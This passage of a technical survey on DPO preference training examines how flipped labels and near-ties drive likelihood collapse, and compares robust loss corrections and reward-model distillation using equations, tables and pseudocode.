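Increasing β does not prevent this, even though β sets the penalty for leaving the reference model. When the reward is finite and known, the penalty limits how far the policy moves, because the best policy depends on r/β. But DPO estimates the reward through the policy itself, and with one label per pair that estimate grows without limit, so r/β does too, however large β is.

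β does change how fast the policy moves. If gradient descent acts directly on the log-odds of winner against loser, these log-odds eventually grow roughly as 1/β times the logarithm of the number of steps. After the same large number of steps, a policy with a larger β has therefore moved less far in the same direction.

### Flipped labels

A flipped label swaps the preferred and rejected responses and changes nothing else. Under the assumptions of Fisch and colleagues, if 20% of the labels are flipped, the optimal policy gives zero probability to the better response in 20% of the pairs. In the previous section, flips at that rate had a milder effect, shrinking a reward difference from 2.20 to 1.05. But that calculation requires many labels on the same pair, or a model that pools similar pairs, so that correct labels can outweigh the flipped ones.

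A real policy does pool similar pairs to some extent, but the DPO gradient works against this. The weight of a pair in the gradient is σ(−d), which is large when the policy ranks the pair opposite to its label. Suppose the policy has learned from other pairs to rank new pairs correctly, with a difference of 3. A correctly labelled pair then has a weight of 0.05, and a flipped one has a weight of 0.95. If a fifth of the labels are flipped, their share of the total weight rises from 20% early in training, when all differences are near zero, to 83% at this point. As the policy fits the correct labels better, more of the remaining training therefore goes into fitting the wrong ones.

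### How the preferred response can lose probability

Policy B is optimal, but training may not find it. Fisch and colleagues study where gradient descent leads in a bag-of-words model, which gives each word a score and draws each word of a response independently, with probability proportional to e^score.

In a small example, the vocabulary has four words: "blue", "light", "scatters" and "reflects". The preferred response is "blue light scatters" and the dispreferred response is "blue light reflects". Every word's score starts at zero, so each of the 64 possible three-word responses has a probability of 1.6%. "Blue" and "light" occur in both responses and cancel out of the loss, so each training step raises the score of "scatters" and lowers that of "reflects" by the same amount. With β = 0.5, the probabilities change as follows.

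| Difference d | "blue light scatters" | "blue light reflects" | "scatters scatters scatters" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 0.69 | 2.2% | 0.5% | 8.8% |
| 1 | 2.1% | 0.3% | 15% |
| 3 | 0.19% | 0.0005% | 75% |
| 10 | 0.0000002% | almost 0 | 99.97% |

The probability of the preferred response rises slightly at first, then falls almost to zero. It depends on "blue" and "light" as well as "scatters", and those two words become less likely as "scatters" comes to dominate. The loss falls throughout because the probability of the dispreferred response shrinks even faster.

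Fisch and colleagues prove two general results about this model. First, an upper bound on the preferred response's probability never rises during training. The bound starts at 1, far above the actual probability, so the result allows an early gain like the one in the table. Second, the preferred response becomes less likely relative to sequences that repeat a single word, the one whose count in the preferred response most exceeds its count in the rejected response. This effect is stronger when the two responses are similar.

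Real language models take context into account and would rarely write "scatters scatters scatters". But Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, found a comparable effect in real models. Each prompt was a statement, and the model had to say in one word whether it agreed. The researchers first fine-tuned each model on the preferred words, then trained it with DPO on a single randomly chosen prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred word's probability during training, averaged over ten runs.

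| Model | Preferred over dispreferred | Probability of the preferred word | Notable words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", but also "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" with a leading space, but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "no", but also "yes", "Yeah" |

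The first row is harmless because the output still means yes, but in the others some of the probability went to words with the opposite meaning. Razin and colleagues explain this through the vectors a model uses to score each possible next word. DPO moves the model's internal state in the direction of the winner's vector minus the loser's. The vectors for "No" and "Never" have much in common, and the subtraction removes the shared part. The remaining direction may raise the score of "Yes" more than that of "No".

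For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from the model's internal vectors. They sum the vectors over the positions in each response, which gives h_w for the preferred response and h_l for the other. The score is the inner product of h_w and h_l minus the squared length of h_w. They trained models on groups of 512 pairs, with scores that differed between groups. Preferred responses lost more probability in the higher-scoring groups and gained probability in the lowest-scoring ones. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one response into the other, did not predict the losses, although Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues had suggested in *Smaug* (2024) that a small edit distance was the cause.

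### How far real training runs go

Fisch and colleagues' result relies on separate parameters for each response and on training to the minimum, neither of which holds in practice.

Shared parameters alone do not remove the problem. *Mind the Gap* (2026) proves that if some setting of a model's shared parameters ranks every training pair as labelled, DPO can lower the loss by making all the differences grow without limit. The paper treats this as an advantage of DPO, because a low loss then implies a correct ranking of the training pairs. But when some labels are flipped, the same growth makes the policy increasingly confident in the wrong rankings. A policy with billions of parameters, trained on tens of thousands of pairs, can probably fit most of the flipped labels too.

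*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows that when a policy is too limited to fit every label, DPO finds the closest reward the policy can express, giving more weight to pairs that judges compared more often. The resulting policy can reverse a true preference or earn a lower average reward than the model it started from.

Stopping early matters more. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) reports that DPO rarely corrects pairs in which the reference model finds the loser more likely than the winner. The share of pairs that trained models ranked correctly was 19 to 59 percentage points below what perfect optimisation would achieve. This is because the DPO loss measures change from the reference model. Suppose the reference model makes the loser e²⁰ times as likely as the winner, which is quite possible for long responses. With β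 = 0.1, raising the implicit reward difference from 0 to 1 cuts the loss by more than half but leaves the loser about 22,000 times as likely as the winner. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) describes such pairs as having a negative target margin, which allows a policy to reach a low loss on them while still favouring the loser.

Real runs can nevertheless reach very large differences in implicit reward. *ACPO* (2026) tracks these rewards for a model for images and text during DPO training. The preferred response's reward rose briefly and then fell to about +2, while the dispreferred response's reward fell to −25, which accounts for nearly all of the difference between them. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a difference of 27 means that only about one judge in 500 billion would disagree with the label. The paper describes this as falling likelihood, but the preferred response's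 reward was still positive, so that response remained more likely than under the reference model.

In many other runs, the probability of the preferred response does fall below its starting point. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on DPO's tendency to drive the probabilities of both responses towards zero. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) tracked the average log-probability of several kinds of response on 500 programming examples. Under DPO, the average fell for every kind, and it fell fastest for the dispreferred response and its close variants.

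In the experiments of *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), the lost probability went to the response that was already most likely under the model. Pushing down an already improbable response also lowers the probability of nearly every other response, and the most likely response gains what they lose. In the bag-of-words model, the gain went to a repeated word instead, but in both cases the preferred response in the data need not become more likely.

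A single DPO step usually works as intended. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) tested 64 prompts one at a time, and one step made the preferred response more likely and the dispreferred one less likely. It also made responses similar in meaning to the preferred one more likely. The paper suggests that such spillover between examples can make preferred responses less likely when a model trains on a whole dataset. The single-prompt experiment by Razin and colleagues shows that this can also happen without spillover, after many steps on one pair.

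### When falling likelihood does harm

Preferred responses normally lose some probability during DPO. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on these responses first, so they are roughly what it would already write. Their average implicit reward is then about −β times a KL divergence, so it cannot be positive. Any movement away from the reference model lowers this average, even movement towards better answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that as the preferred responses lost probability, the win rate judged by GPT-4 first rose and then declined.

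The loss is more dangerous when most of the alternatives are bad. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites four earlier papers in which DPO tended to make models worse at mathematics and reasoning, where only a few responses are correct. Razin and colleagues found a more worrying case in safety training whose only goal was to make models refuse unsafe prompts. They had two chat models each write two responses per prompt, marked refusals as preferred, and trained the models with DPO. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar falls on new prompts.

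In over 70% of these pairs, both responses were refusals. These pairs were ties in the sense of the previous section, yet DPO still sharply lowered the probability of one refusal. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the least similar responses, refusal rates rose instead. So DPO can do serious damage even when hardly any label is wrong, if it is trained to create a large difference between two nearly equivalent responses.

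### Overoptimisation without a reward model

*Scaling Laws* also shows that DPO can start to make a model worse before any pair has appeared twice. The experiments used models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, trained on Reddit summaries with DPO and two variants with different loss functions, at seven values of β. With a small β, the 6.9-billion-parameter models were often at their best after only a quarter of the data and then got worse. The smallest model began to decline almost immediately. IPO, the variant that aims for a fixed difference instead of an unlimited one, was less prone to the decline, as one would expect if unlimited differences were part of the cause.

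More training can help even when labels are noisy. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with DPO improved on its second pass through the data. Its win rate against a model trained for two passes on clean labels rose from 37.8% to 50.0% with clean labels, and from 26.4% to 34.5% at the highest flip rate. Liang and colleagues saw performance worsen when they went from one pass to three on noisy summaries. The smaller model may have avoided memorising the flipped labels because training updated only a small set of added parameters, or because two passes were too few.

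Developers therefore can't rely on a fixed number of passes or on training statistics to decide when to stop. In the *Scaling Laws* experiments, neither the DPO loss nor the share of pairs ranked correctly had much relation to the win rate. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) add that the loss on held-out pairs is also unreliable, because it is a poor measure of the quality of the responses the policy writes. The only dependable check is to sample responses and judge them.

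Barla and colleagues also relate overoptimisation to gaps in the data. DPO's theoretical guarantees require pairs that cover the responses of every policy it might choose, and no real dataset has that coverage. Without it, DPO can produce a policy far worse than one that stays close to the data. According to *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024), reinforcement learning against a fitted reward model has the same theoretical weakness. A separate reward model can therefore make the infinite differences finite, but it does not fill the gaps in the data.

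## Correcting the loss for wrong labels

A developer who suspects label errors can keep DPO's structure, with no separate reward model, and change only the loss. The simplest corrections use one fixed number, such as the error rate ε. Later methods allow for a range of possible errors, or estimate which labels are wrong while the policy trains.

### cDPO, rDPO and IPO

Let d again be the policy's implicit reward for the labelled winner minus its implicit reward for the labelled loser, and let ℓ(d) = −log σ(d) be the DPO loss. The loss on the reversed label is then ℓ(−d).

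Eric Mitchell proposed label smoothing for DPO, or cDPO, in a note in 2023. It treats each label as right with probability 1 − ε:

cDPO loss = (1 − ε) ℓ(d) + ε ℓ(−d).

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the loss on the reversed label instead of adding it. The result is the debiased loss, rDPO:

rDPO loss = [(1 − ε) ℓ(d) − ε ℓ(−d)] / (1 − 2ε).

If ε is known, this loss is unbiased, meaning that its average over random flips equals the DPO loss on the unflipped label. The recorded label is right with probability 1 − ε and reversed with probability ε, so the average is

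{(1 − ε)[(1 − ε) ℓ(d) − ε ℓ(−d)] + ε[(1 − ε) ℓ(−d) − ε ℓ(d)]} / (1 − 2ε)

= [(1 − ε)² − ε²] ℓ(d) / (1 − 2ε) = ℓ(d).

The two ℓ(−d) terms cancel, and (1 − ε)² − ε² equals 1 − 2ε.

IPO, which Azar and colleagues introduced in 2023, has no error rate. It replaces the logarithmic loss with a squared distance from a fixed target:

IPO loss = (d/β − 1/(2β))².

The quantity d/β is the change in the log-odds of winner against loser since the start of training. IPO's target for this change is 1/(2β), so its target for d is ½ whatever β is.

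With many labels on one pair, rDPO recovers the true difference, as proved. In the earlier example, 90% of careful judges prefer y₁, which gives a true difference of 2.20. Flips at ε = 0.2 reduce the observed share to 74%, so DPO learns a difference of 1.05, while rDPO recovers 2.20. cDPO adds smoothing on top of the flips, which shrinks its difference further, to 0.59. IPO learns the observed share minus ½, which is 0.24 with the flips and 0.40 without them. Flips therefore multiply IPO's difference by 1 − 2ε on every pair, and a developer who knows ε can correct for this with a smaller β, which does not work for DPO.

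### The same losses on a single label

Most datasets have one label per pair, which changes the ranking of the methods. The table gives the loss for one such pair at ε = 0.2.

| Difference d | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.51 | −0.02 |
| 1.39 | 0.22 | 0.50 | −0.24 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.65 | −0.95 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 2.00 | −3.33 |

DPO's loss approaches zero as d goes to infinity. cDPO's loss is lowest at d = log(0.8/0.2) = log 4 ≈ 1.39, and IPO's at its constant, d = ½. rDPO's loss has no minimum. At large d it keeps falling by ε/(1 − 2ε) per unit of d, or one third when ε = 0.2, so rDPO pushes towards an extreme policy harder than DPO, whose gradient shrinks to zero.

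A finite difference can still mean a large change in the policy. With β = 0.1, cDPO's difference of 1.39 multiplies the reference model's ratio of winner to loser probability by about a million, and IPO's difference of ½ multiplies it by 148.

rDPO is unbiased only on average, so it needs pairs whose errors can cancel. Take the policy from the previous section, which ranks new pairs correctly with a difference of 3 while a fifth of the labels are flipped. Under rDPO each correct label pushes that difference up with a weight of 0.38, and each flipped label pushes it down with a weight of 1.29. The average push is 0.8 × 0.38 − 0.2 × 1.29, or about +0.05, exactly what clean labels would give. Under DPO it is −0.15. This only works if all these pairs move the policy along a shared direction. A large policy that can fit each label separately has no such averaging, and rDPO then drives every pair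 to an extreme, including the flipped ones.

Several votes on the same pair help only if they are divided enough. If a share f of the votes goes to y₁, rDPO in effect replaces f with (f − ε)/(1 − 2ε), and its minimum is finite only when that number lies between 0 and 1. At ε = 0.2, seven votes out of ten give a finite difference and nine out of ten do not. A higher error rate also gives each label more weight. At ε = 0.4, rDPO multiplies the loss on the label by 3 and subtracts twice the loss on its reverse, so chance patterns in a small dataset have a large effect. With few labels, rDPO's unbiased loss is therefore riskier than the biased losses of cDPO and IPO, which have finite minima, unless the developer stops training early or limits the differences in another way.

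### Dr. DPO and DPO-PRO

Distributionally robust methods optimise a policy for the worst distribution in a neighbourhood around the observed data, without assuming a known error rate. Dr. DPO, from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025), defines this neighbourhood by KL divergence over whole preference pairs.

Dr. DPO's training loss gives less weight to pairs that contradict the policy. Training on the literal worst case would do the opposite and defend poorly against flips, because it gives extra weight to the pairs with the highest loss, and flipped pairs usually have a high loss. Dr. DPO weights each pair in proportion to exp(−ℓ(d)/β′), where β′ is a second constant. With β′ = 1 the weight is σ(d). In the example with a difference of 3, a flipped pair then pushes as hard as a correct one, and flipped pairs supply 20% of the total push instead of 83%.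 Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, tried σ(d) as a fixed weight and got win rates within four points of Dr. DPO's in all six settings.

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, object that a neighbourhood over whole pairs includes prompts and responses that almost never occur, which makes training too cautious. Their method, DPO-PRO, trusts the prompts and responses and doubts only the preference. It starts from an estimate q of the share of judges who prefer y₁ and considers every share p that satisfies

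(p − q)² ≤ ρ q(1 − q),

where ρ sets the width of the range. It then trains on the p with the highest loss, which is always the end of the range that contradicts the policy. If the policy favours y₁, that end is q − √(ρ q(1 − q)), or 0 if this is negative. No search is needed, so the method costs hardly more than DPO.

For the pair on which 77 in 100 judges prefer the shorter answer, ρ = 0.1 lowers the share from 0.77 to 0.637, and the difference settles at 0.56 instead of 1.2. Any pair with q between about 0.35 and 0.65 settles at zero, which is sensible for a near-tie. But with a single binary label, q is 0 or 1, so the range has no width and DPO-PRO reduces to DPO. The method therefore needs graded preferences, which can come from repeated votes, an AI judge's probabilities or a reward model's scores. Where only binary labels exist, Kim and colleagues suggest smoothing them first, as cDPO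 does.

DPO-PRO's own tests give it mixed support. They used Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, trained on the UltraFeedback dataset. A reward model supplied the preferences and also served as the oracle, and the preferences were corrupted by mixing each q with its reverse. With 30% of the reverse mixed in, Dr. DPO's responses beat the dataset's preferred ones 29.1% of the time and DPO's 28.2%, against at most 27.8% for DPO-PRO. GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, ranked the methods in the same order. DPO-PRO led at 60%, but at that level the training data favours the worse response, so the lead means only that DPO-PRO learned less from the data.

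In a second task, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters wrote rules for allocating phone calls in a maternal health programme. At the 30% noise level, DPO-PRO won 63.9% of its comparisons and DPO won 45.0%. Without added noise, DPO-PRO won 35.3% and DPO won 55.0%. Kim and colleagues fixed ρ at 0.1 throughout this task, and a range that wide evidently hurts performance a lot when the preferences are good.

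### Estimating which labels to trust

A wrong label can only be identified using other evidence, and during DPO training the most readily available evidence is the policy itself. If the policy has learned from thousands of pairs that clear answers win, a label that favours a muddled one looks suspicious. ROPO, by Liang and colleagues, uses this evidence in two ways. Its loss limits the influence of pairs the policy is uncertain about, and between rounds of training it filters out pairs that look mislabelled.

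RE-PO, which Cao and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, keeps all the pairs and estimates how reliable each annotator is. It adapts expectation-maximisation, a procedure that alternates between guessing hidden facts (here, which labels are right) and refitting the model to those guesses. It works as follows when applied to DPO.

1. Give every annotator a starting reliability η, the probability that one of their labels is right. In the main experiments this is 0.9.
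2. For each pair in a batch, compute p = σ(d), the probability that the current policy assigns to the label.
3. Combine the two by Bayes' rule into the probability that the label is right: w = pη / [pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)].
4. Hold w fixed and take a training step on w ℓ(d) + (1 − w) ℓ(−d).
5. Move each annotator's η a tenth of the way towards the average w of their labels in the batch, then go on to the next batch.

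At the start of training, d is near zero, so p is about 0.5, w is about 0.9, and the method behaves like cDPO with ε = 0.1. As d moves away from zero, w starts to differ between labels. With η still at 0.9, a label that matches the policy's ranking at d = 3 gets w = 0.99, and one that contradicts it at d = −3 gets w = 0.31. The second label's gradient weight is then 0.26, compared with 0.95 under DPO.

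If an annotator is right more than half the time, w is always larger than p, so the step still moves the policy towards the recorded label, only more weakly. Cao and colleagues write that training turns towards the opposite preference when w is low, but the formula rules this out for such an annotator. A suspicious label instead has almost no effect, and the policy can learn the opposite ranking only from other pairs.

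In one example from Cao and colleagues, a prompt asked for a single number from 1 to 14 and nothing else. The preferred response gave the right number but then went on to a series of invented problems, while the rejected one added only a short explanation. RE-PO estimated a probability of 0.037 that this label was right. Cao and colleagues also prove that the reliability estimates converge to the true values if the policy's probabilities already match the true preferences. They acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could lead RE-PO to treat wrong labels as reliable.

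PLC-DPO adds an explicit category for ties. Cho and colleagues subtract a running average from d and divide by a running standard deviation to get a score z, which sets the weights on three losses: ℓ(d), for a correct label, has a weight that grows with z; ℓ(−d), for a flipped label, has one that grows with −z; and log(1 + e^|d|), for a tie, has one that grows with −|z|. The tie loss is smallest at d = 0, so it discourages the policy from favouring either response. Training starts as plain DPO and adds the correction after about the first 7%, mostly on pairs where one weight clearly dominates. Unlike RE-PO, this method can reverse a label. It can also wrongly doubt a correct label when the policy favours the winner less than usual, because z compares each pair with the average pair.

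Qu and colleagues learn the weights instead of deriving them from a formula. In their meta-reweighted DPO, a small network takes the implicit rewards of the two responses and outputs a weight for the pair. To train this network without clean labels, they translate prompts into Chinese and back and check whether the policy still prefers the same response. Each step makes a trial update of the policy, measures this consistency on pairs where the policy is fairly confident, and raises the weights of pairs whose updates improved consistency. It then makes the real update with the new weights. On Reddit summaries with 20% of labels flipped, correct labels ended up with an average weight of 0.72 and flipped ones with 0.33. On dialogues with 40% flipped, the averages barely differed, at 0.52 and 0.50.

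### Results with random flips and with unaltered labels

Qu and colleagues offer the cleanest comparison of the simple losses. They randomly flipped labels in two datasets of human preferences, trained Llama-2-7B with each method for one pass through the data, and had GPT-5.1 compare each model's responses with those of a DPO model on 800 prompts. Because many comparisons were ties, the table shows the percentage each method won minus the percentage it lost.

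| Method | Summaries, 20% flipped | Summaries, 40% flipped | Dialogues, 20% flipped | Dialogues, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cDPO | −21.9 | −14.8 | −20.8 | −9.3 |
| IPO | −41.5 | −13.1 | −33.6 | −11.4 |
| rDPO | +32.9 | +41.1 | +25.3 | +22.1 |
| Dr. DPO | +44.4 | +36.5 | +40.1 | +23.6 |
| Meta-reweighted DPO | +47.6 | +49.5 | +44.9 | +24.0 |

rDPO beat DPO in every case despite having no minimum on a single label. One pass through the data, with updates to only a small set of added parameters, probably left it little chance to fit individual labels, so the errors could cancel. cDPO and IPO did worse than DPO, perhaps because their modest targets kept the policy close to where it started. A longer run on a smaller dataset could well favour them.

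Random flips are the noise that rDPO assumes. They are also easy for the other methods to detect, because a flipped label on a clear pair contradicts the rest of what the policy has learned. Cho and colleagues tested whether the methods still help without random flips. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on two public datasets, with the original labels and with 20% or 30% flipped at random. A reward model compared each trained model with one trained by DPO on the same labels, so a 50% win rate means no gain.

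| Training labels | Dr. DPO | RE-PO | ROPO | PLC-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nectar, original | 46.2% | 46.0% | 25.9% | 50.0% |
| Nectar, 20% flipped | 51.8% | 49.4% | 56.5% | 56.5% |
| Nectar, 30% flipped | 54.3% | 55.1% | 69.3% | 72.3% |
| ORPO-mix, original | 50.8% | 49.2% | 50.3% | 50.9% |
| ORPO-mix, 20% flipped | 50.6% | 49.4% | 62.0% | 60.5% |
| ORPO-mix, 30% flipped | 51.9% | 49.8% | 68.7% | 69.5% |

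No method produced a meaningful gain on the original labels, and ROPO lost badly on Nectar. (Cho and colleagues also report scores for "rDPO", but the paper they cite for it is about length bias, so they may have tested a different loss.) PLC-DPO and ROPO did better on UltraFeedback's original labels, winning 60.7% and 59.6% of comparisons with DPO, averaged over three base models and seven sets of prompts. Dr. DPO and RE-PO stayed near 50%.

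The PLC-DPO gain on UltraFeedback seems to come from changing labels. In a test with a smaller model, removing the option to reverse labels cut the average win rate from 59.0% to 51.6%. It is less clear whether the reversed labels were wrong, because the reward model that judged the results disagreed with 22.9% of the dataset's labels, and a policy could score higher with this judge just by departing from the dataset. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also preferred PLC-DPO to DPO, but by a smaller margin (61%, compared with the reward model's 77%, on one set of 80 questions).

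Cao and colleagues also report gains for RE-PO on unaltered labels. They trained on data built from UltraFeedback prompts. The data does not identify annotators, so RE-PO treated all the labels as coming from one annotator. The gains are in win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares responses with reference answers and a correction removes the advantage of longer responses.

| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
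|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.5% | 40.8% |
| cDPO | 29.7% | 41.3% |
| rDPO | 28.1% | 37.3% |
| RE-PO applied to DPO | 35.5% | 44.1% |
| IPO | 30.8% | 43.6% |
| RE-PO applied to IPO | 32.9% | 48.3% |

The 7-point gain on Mistral depends on the settings. Other starting reliabilities gave 30.9 to 31.4%, and other update speeds gave 30.1 to 33.4%, so a gain of 2 to 5 points is a safer expectation. RE-PO has to turn each loss into a probability, and for IPO this replaces the squared loss with a logistic one that has no fixed target. That change alone may account for some of the gain over IPO.

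Better evidence comes from MultiPref, a human preference dataset that records which of 227 annotators gave each label. Compared with DPO, RE-PO raised the win rate from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama, and the gains were nearly the same with a different AI judge. MultiPref suits the method because some of its annotators are less reliable than others. Cho and colleagues found no gain from RE-PO on UltraFeedback, where it had no annotators to distinguish, although they also used different responses, models and a different judge.

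### When one error rate is the wrong description

The main objection to cDPO and rDPO is that they assume every pair has the same probability ε of a flipped label, and few real datasets fit this assumption. When two responses are almost equally good, there is no correct label to flip. A bias shared by annotators also causes errors on some pairs and none on others.

Near-ties cause harm when a developer mistakes disagreement between judges for labelling error. Suppose that 77% of judges prefer the shorter answer about the sky, all of them record their preference correctly, and the developer sets ε = 0.2 because judges often disagree. With many votes on the pair, rDPO corrects the share to (0.77 − 0.2)/0.6, or 95%, and learns a difference of 2.9 instead of 1.2. With ε = 0.25, the corrected share exceeds 100% and the difference grows without limit. The published figure of 20–40% noise mostly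 measures disagreement, so it is dangerous to use as an estimate of ε. cDPO errs in the safer direction and would learn a difference of 0.67 at ε = 0.2.

Bias is a worse problem, because rDPO corrects for random noise. In the earlier example, judges who prefer longer answers choose the better, shorter answer only 31% of the time, which implies a difference of −0.8. These labels contain no random noise, but rDPO with ε = 0.2 still corrects 31% to 18% and learns a difference of −1.5, which strengthens the wrong ranking.

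Some loss corrections do account for ties. DPO-PRO shrinks the differences on close pairs without using an error rate, and PLC-DPO has a loss for ties. When Cho and colleagues replaced 30% of UltraFeedback pairs with pairs whose responses had equal scores, PLC-DPO won 68.5% of comparisons with DPO, while RE-PO, which has no tie category, won 51.6%. PLC-DPO distinguished ties less clearly when the disagreement came from real annotators. In MultiPref, its average weight on the tie category was 0.081 for pairs on which annotators were unanimous and 0.100 for pairs that most annotators called a tie.

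The theory also holds without a uniform flip rate. Qu and colleagues let the probability of a flip depend on the pair and on the direction of the preference, and show that suitable weights still recover the clean solution. But these weights depend on the true preference, which the developer doesn't know. Their method, like RE-PO and PLC-DPO, estimates it from the policy, which has learned from the same labels. If most annotators favour long answers, the policy will too. RE-PO will then rate the careful minority as unreliable, PLC-DPO may reverse their labels, and the policy will pass the translation test because it prefers the long answer in both versions of the prompt. Cho and colleagues concede that their evidence can fail when the policy and the reference model share systematic errors.

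A small set of trusted labels could expose such a bias. Qu and colleagues tried using one instead of the translation test, and it did better in some settings and worse in others. However, they had corrupted the training data only by flipping labels at random, and a policy can largely detect random flips without outside help.

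## Distilling a reward model into the policy

The corrections in the previous section adjust the labels' influence during policy training. Reward-model distillation removes the labels from this stage. For each pair, the policy instead learns from the difference between a reward model's scores for the two responses, which is a finite number rather than a binary label. Training is otherwise much like DPO, using a fixed set of pairs and generating no new responses.

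### The procedure

The name comes from knowledge distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Fisch and colleagues apply the idea in three steps.

1. Fit a reward model r, the teacher, to the labelled pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss.
2. Score both responses in every pair once, and store the difference t = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).
3. Train the policy so that its implicit reward difference d matches t.

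The third step minimises the average over pairs of the distillation loss

(t − d)², where d = β log(π(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)) − β log(π(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)).

In pseudocode:

```
fit r to the labelled pairs
for each (x, y1, y2):
    t   = r(x, y1) - r(x, y2)
    ref = log π_ref(y1|x) - log π_ref(y2|x)
    store t and ref
for each batch of pairs:
    d    = β * (log π(y1|x) - log π(y2|x) - ref)
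    loss = mean of (t - d)²
    take a gradient step on π
```

Only the first line uses the labels. Swapping y₁ and y₂ reverses the sign of both t and d, so the loss is the same whichever response won.

In the example of the two answers about the sky, let both have equal probability under the reference model, with β = 1 and a teacher that scores the shorter answer 1.2 higher. Before training, the policy equals the reference model, so d = 0 and the loss is 1.2² = 1.44. The loss reaches zero at d = 1.2, where the policy gives the shorter answer a probability of 0.77 and the longer one 0.23. The table compares this loss with the DPO loss on a single label favouring the shorter answer.

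| Difference d | Probability of the shorter answer | Distillation loss | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.44 | 0.69 |
| 1.2 | 0.77 | 0 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 3.24 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 77.44 | 0.00005 |

DPO would keep pushing the probability towards 1, or towards 0 if the pair's only label were flipped. Under distillation, a flipped label affects the policy only by changing the reward model's scores, and those may hardly change if the reward model was fitted to thousands of similar pairs.

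The squared error doesn't guarantee that the teacher's rewards are sensible. The teacher minimises the same logarithmic loss as DPO, and if it had a separate parameter for each response, it would learn infinite reward differences too. Fisch and colleagues reply that any real reward model outputs finite numbers, which rules out policies with zero probabilities, and that developers can easily regularise a reward model. Developers can also use accuracy on held-out pairs to decide when to stop its training early. But a finite difference can still be large and wrong. If the teacher has memorised a flipped label and gives that pair a difference of −10, the policy will learn the full error.

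### When distillation finds the optimal policy

Fisch and colleagues prove in Theorem 1, their main theoretical result, that the policy with the lowest distillation loss, among all possible policies, is also the optimum of the KL-regularised objective used in reinforcement learning. This holds if r is the true reward and is finite everywhere, the reference model gives every response nonzero probability, and the training data cover every prompt and every pair of responses.

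The proof starts from the optimal policy, π_ref · exp(r/β) / Z(x), whose implicit reward equals r apart from a term that depends only on the prompt. Its reward differences therefore match the teacher's on every pair, and its loss is zero, the minimum for an average of squares. Any other policy with zero loss must have the same log-probability differences between responses, so for each prompt its probabilities equal the optimal policy's times a common factor. Since both sets of probabilities sum to one, that factor is one and the policies are identical.

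The theorem assumes slightly more coverage than its proof needs. Reward differences can be summed across pairs, so it is enough for the pairs to link all the responses to a prompt in a chain. But a language model can write far more responses to a prompt than any dataset could include, and a preference dataset typically has only two per prompt.

Adding a third answer, "it just is", to the earlier example shows the drawback of scoring only those two. The reference model gives the three answers probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Suppose the teacher would score "it just is" 2 points below the longer answer and 3.2 below the shorter one, but the training data contain only the labelled pair.

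| Policy, β = 1 | Shorter answer | Longer answer | "It just is" | Loss on the labelled pair | Loss on shorter answer against "it just is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.44 | 10.24 |
| True optimum | 0.757 | 0.228 | 0.015 | 0 | 0 |
| Result of gradient descent | 0.635 | 0.191 | 0.174 | 0 | 6.76 |
| Collapsed policy | 0.00077 | 0.00023 | 0.999 | 0 | 122 |

The last three policies all have zero loss on the labelled pair. Gradient descent reaches the 0.635 policy if each response has its own adjustable score. Training raises the shorter answer's score by 0.6, lowers the longer one's by 0.6 and then stops. It leaves the third answer's score unchanged, so the policy still gives that bad answer 17% of the time.

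The collapsed policy shows that distillation on labelled pairs can share a defect with DPO. Fisch and colleagues analyse distillation on one pair and find that the losing response's probability settles at a finite ratio to the winning response's. However, they hold the winning response's probability fixed, so their result doesn't determine the two responses' total probability.

Distillation does limit how far training moves the policy. In the earlier four-word example with β = 0.5, DPO eventually reduced the probability of the preferred response, "blue light scatters", from 1.6% to almost zero. With a teacher difference of 1.2, distillation would stop with that response at 1.9%, although "scatters scatters scatters" would have risen to 21%. A small β removes most of this protection. At β = 0.1, the same teacher difference requires a change in log-odds five times as large, and the preferred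 response would fall to 0.0006%.

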